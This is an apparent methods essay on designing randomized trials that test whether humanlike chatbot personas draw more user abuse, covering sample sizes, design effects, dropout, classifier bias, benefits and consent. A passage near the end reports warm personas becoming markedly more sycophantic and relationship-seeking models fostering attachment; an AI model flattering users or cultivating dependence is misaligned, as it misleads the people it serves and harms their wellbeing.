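The trial mainly measured how much people used the service and what they produced with it, so it doesn't show whether warmth affected abuse. A team that wanted to measure abuse would also need to change the design, because the two personas differed in five ways, including how they handled conflict. Any difference in abuse could come from how the assistant answered angry users. In the tyre-change experiment by Brendel and colleagues, the chatbot's manner after a mistake was enough to change how many users became abusive.

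### One cue, random assignment and outcomes fixed beforehand

A cleaner trial changes one cue and keeps everything else the same, including the replies to abuse. For example, half the users could meet a chatbot called "Jamie" and the other half the same chatbot called "Account Assistant". Software should assign each person at random and keep them on the same version throughout.

A team can test several cues in one study. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) crossed three cues to make eight designs. Every participant in such a study helps to estimate the effect of all three cues, so it doesn't need three times as many participants as a study of one cue. The team does need more participants if it wants to know whether one cue changes the effect of another.

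The team also needs to check that the cue made the assistant seem more human. In that study, the choice among the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanness, and most of the effect came from writing style. The team could learn little from a change that small about whether humanness affects abuse.

Some of these problems show up before launch. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers played difficult users and chatted with several versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The most common failure was that the versions behaved too similarly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 297 separate participants rate their chatbots before the main trial, on scales such as "robot-like" to "human-like". Using separate participants helps because asking live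 users how human the assistant seems might change how they treat it.

Before the trial starts, the team should write down one main outcome and how to measure it. A reasonable choice is the share of users who verbally abuse the assistant in their first ten messages. The ten-message limit stops a persona from looking worse merely because it keeps people talking longer.

### How many users a trial needs

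Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people needed for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who abuse each one. The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions draw equal abuse, the trial has a 5% chance of showing a difference. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists.

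Suppose 5% of users abuse the plain version and the team wants to detect a rise to 6%. The first part of the formula is 7.85. The second is (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or 1,039. Multiplying them gives about 8,200 people per version. *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula, which gives practically the same answer.

| Abuse the plain version | Abuse the humanlike version | People needed per version |
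|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,800 |
| 10% | 25% | 97 |

The number of users required grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter. For a company, that is the smallest rise in abuse that would make it reject the persona. The Agnes AI trial, with about 4,800 people per persona, could have detected a rise from 5% to about 6.3%.

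A team might also want to test sexual advances and adversarial probing. Testing three outcomes instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by three. Detecting a change in an outcome's rate from 5% to 6% would then require more people, about 10,900 per version.

If the trial finds no significant difference, the team should check the confidence interval before calling the persona safe. With 8,200 people per version and 5% of them abusive in each, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 percentage points less abuse to 0.7 points more, which would rule out a rise of a full point.

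### What the laboratory studies could have missed

The published experiments on humanness and abuse were far smaller. *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of users who are aggressive toward chatbots at about 10%. At that rate, an experiment with 100 people per version can reliably detect an increase only if the share rises to about 25% or more. It would miss a doubling to 20% about half the time. It could hardly detect a reduction in abuse, because the share would have to fall to about 1%.

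Their experiment with a chatbot that made no errors had 175 participants, or about 88 per version if the groups were equal. Presumably, fewer than 10% of users become aggressive toward a chatbot that works. If 2% were aggressive toward the plain version, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise to about 13%. Humanness could therefore double or even triple the number of aggressive users, and the experiment might still find no increase.

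The same experiment's finding on frustration is more informative because everyone can rate their frustration, whereas few people swear. With 88 people per version, the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations in the ratings, so it is decent evidence that humanness doesn't make people much more frustrated with a chatbot that works.

Other small studies have the same weakness. Keijsers and colleagues' experiment with the robot Vector had only 67 participants. If half of one group chose a condescending review, about 81% of the other group would have had to choose one for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

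Small samples also make positive results less trustworthy. Naqvi and colleagues explain that when a small study finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because only large estimates reach significance. The tyre-change experiment had 54 to 59 people per style. Its gap between 0% and 38% is too wide to dismiss, but it would probably be smaller in a larger trial.

### Twenty messages from one person

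A team can't avoid these large numbers just by counting messages instead of people. Although 1,000 users may send 20,000 messages, the messages aren't independent, because someone who has just insulted the assistant is much more likely than other users to do it again.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ measures how alike one user's messages are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different people and 1 if they are all the same. With 20 messages per user and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 20,000 messages carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones.

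Ignoring the design effect makes chance differences look real. With a design effect of 6.7, the true margin of error is about 2.6 times that of a standard test. If the two personas drew the same amount of abuse, the standard test would show a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

Real users also send very different numbers of messages. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average for m when group sizes vary little, and the maximum to be cautious. If half the users send two messages and half send 38, the average is still 20, but the true design effect is about 11.6, which is higher than the average would give.

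Recording a single yes or no for whether each user abused the assistant avoids the problem. The sample-size table then applies without correction.

### Ways a trial can mislead

Novelty can make an effect look larger or smaller than it will be later. In a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, Kirk and colleagues compared models that sought a relationship with the user with models that avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. On Agnes AI, by contrast, the warm persona increased the number of sessions, and this effect grew during the trial.

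The team can spot this by tracking the gap between the versions each week. Three or four weeks seems a sensible minimum. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that by the third week people saw a new chatbot much as they saw their own AI companions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. Testing on new users, as Li, Li and colleagues did, also avoids measuring existing users' annoyance at losing a familiar persona.

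**Letting users choose their own persona** can undo the random assignment. Suppose a company assigns 10,000 people to each version, and 5% of each group are abusive whichever version they get. Half of the abusive users in the plain group then switch to the humanlike version because they want a person to insult. Now 2.6% of the people using the plain version are abusive, compared with 7.3% of those using the humanlike one, even though the rate is still 5% in both assigned groups. The company should rely on the rates by assigned group, and treat a large gap between them and the rates by version used as a sign that switching has skewed the comparison.

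Letting users adjust a chatbot's personality may also change how human it seems. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did this with sliders as they talked to a chatbot, and they reported seeing it as more humanlike and trusting it more.

Removing the settings menu doesn't entirely prevent switching, because a user can ask the assistant to act more like a friend or a tool. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models that got their manner from written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers avoided most of this shift by directly altering the model's internal activity. A company that can't do this should check samples of later messages to see whether the personas still differ.

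Dropout skews the comparison if the two versions lose different kinds of users. If hostile users quickly give up on the plain version but stay to taunt the humanlike one, the plain version will look more civil in the final week. The team should compare how many people leave each version and how they behaved before leaving. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to either version, even those who left.

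Dropout affects surveys more than logs, since people who have left rarely answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and got only 439 back about a year later. It corrected for dropout statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data. Kirk and colleagues had less to correct, because they paid participants and about 91% of those who started reached the final session, with no difference between versions.

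### When the classifier makes different mistakes

The most serious threat to the test may be errors in the software that labels the messages. A warm persona can attract more roleplay, and a classifier may mislabel a villain's lines as abuse of the assistant. The warm persona could then appear to draw more abuse even if both versions had the same share of abusive users.

| Share of all users | Plain version | Humanlike version |
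|---|---|---|
| Really abusive | 5% | 5% |
| Abusive and flagged | 4% | 4% |
| Flagged by mistake | 1% | 4% |
| Total flagged | 5% | 8% |

The company would wrongly conclude that humanness had raised abuse by three points, and a bigger trial would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of messages and use the labels to correct the classifier separately for each version. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that a pooled correction can leave a false difference between versions. In this example, the classifier overcounts by 0 percentage points for one version and 3 for the other. If the company pools equal samples from both, it subtracts the average error of 1.5 points from each and gets 3.5% and 6.5%. These are still three points apart, and labelling more messages doesn't close the gap. Subtracting each version's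 own error gives 5% for both.

The hand-labelled sample also limits precision. With 1,000 users checked per version in this example, the correction alone would leave the gap uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. That is too imprecise to detect a one-point rise, however many users the classifier has processed.

Checkers also need to read messages that the classifier did not flag. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found that a model used on job adverts produced positive labels that passed inspection but tended to miss better-paid remote jobs, which made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% smaller than it was. Similarly, a classifier could be right about every insult it flags and still miss the sarcasm that one persona attracts. Someone should mask the assistant's name before the messages are checked, so that the checkers don't know which version a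 user had.

A second classifier is a cheaper check. *RAW* (2026), which examines refusals in real chat logs, repeated its analysis with labels from an independent model. If two classifiers disagree about which persona draws more abuse, the result depends on the labelling. Even if they agree, both may mislabel roleplay in the same way.

The assistant's mistakes can also differ between versions. When Kirk and colleagues moved their model from its coldest setting to its warmest, its score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Scores on most of their tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little within the narrower range they used in the trials. Staff should grade a random sample of answers from each version, because a persona that gives worse answers could draw more abuse for that reason alone.

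It takes far more people to test whether humanness matters mainly after a failure. If 10% of users run into a failure, detecting a rise in abuse from 5% to 6% among those users takes about 82,000 people per version.

### Benefits to measure alongside abuse

The trial should measure how much a humanlike persona helps people, because a large enough benefit might justify a small rise in abuse. Engagement is the easiest benefit to detect and to overrate. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike design increased the number of messages by a quarter of a standard deviation but didn't significantly increase trust, as measured by behaviour, across the whole sample. People may send more messages because they enjoy the assistant or because they need more attempts to get an answer.

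Measures of usefulness are more informative. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month, but no more helpful. On Agnes AI, the warm persona increased the number of files people created by 12.3% overall, but had no significant effect in the first session on people who came to get a task done. A bank should therefore care most about whether customers solved their problem without a human agent.

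Trust is a benefit only when it is warranted, so a team should check whether users also accept the assistant's wrong answers. The team should also monitor attachment. Relationship-seeking models made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their weekly conversations ended, with no detectable improvement in emotional or social health after a month. A companion company might be tempted to treat that sadness as a sign of loyalty.

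### Consent, privacy and minors

People who know that a company is counting their insults will probably write fewer of them, so fully informed consent could distort the results. One compromise is to ask users to join a study of different versions of the assistant, tell them that software and staff may analyse their conversations, and explain the exact purpose afterwards. Users who refuse should keep their access to the service. Someone outside the product team should judge whether these safeguards are enough, particularly if the trial involves sexual content or deliberately planted errors.

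Kirk and colleagues' safeguards are a good starting point. The researchers obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the team to harm. They also gave participants information each week and a longer explanation at the end. A company should add a rule for stopping early if one version causes serious harm.

People were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the relationship-seeking models, so a warm persona can increase the privacy risk even if the chatbot doesn't ask for that information. The company can limit the risk by storing only the labels it needs, removing names before anyone reads a conversation, and deleting the text once checkers have finished with it.

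The trial should admit only adults, and the age check should come before random assignment. Some minors will still get through. If a conversation reveals that a user is a minor, staff should move that user to the protections for minors at once and record how many they removed from each version. If users talk about themselves more with one version, staff may find and remove more minors from it, so the remaining users in the two groups could differ. The results would apply only to adults, so a company shouldn't use them to justify giving the persona to teenagers.
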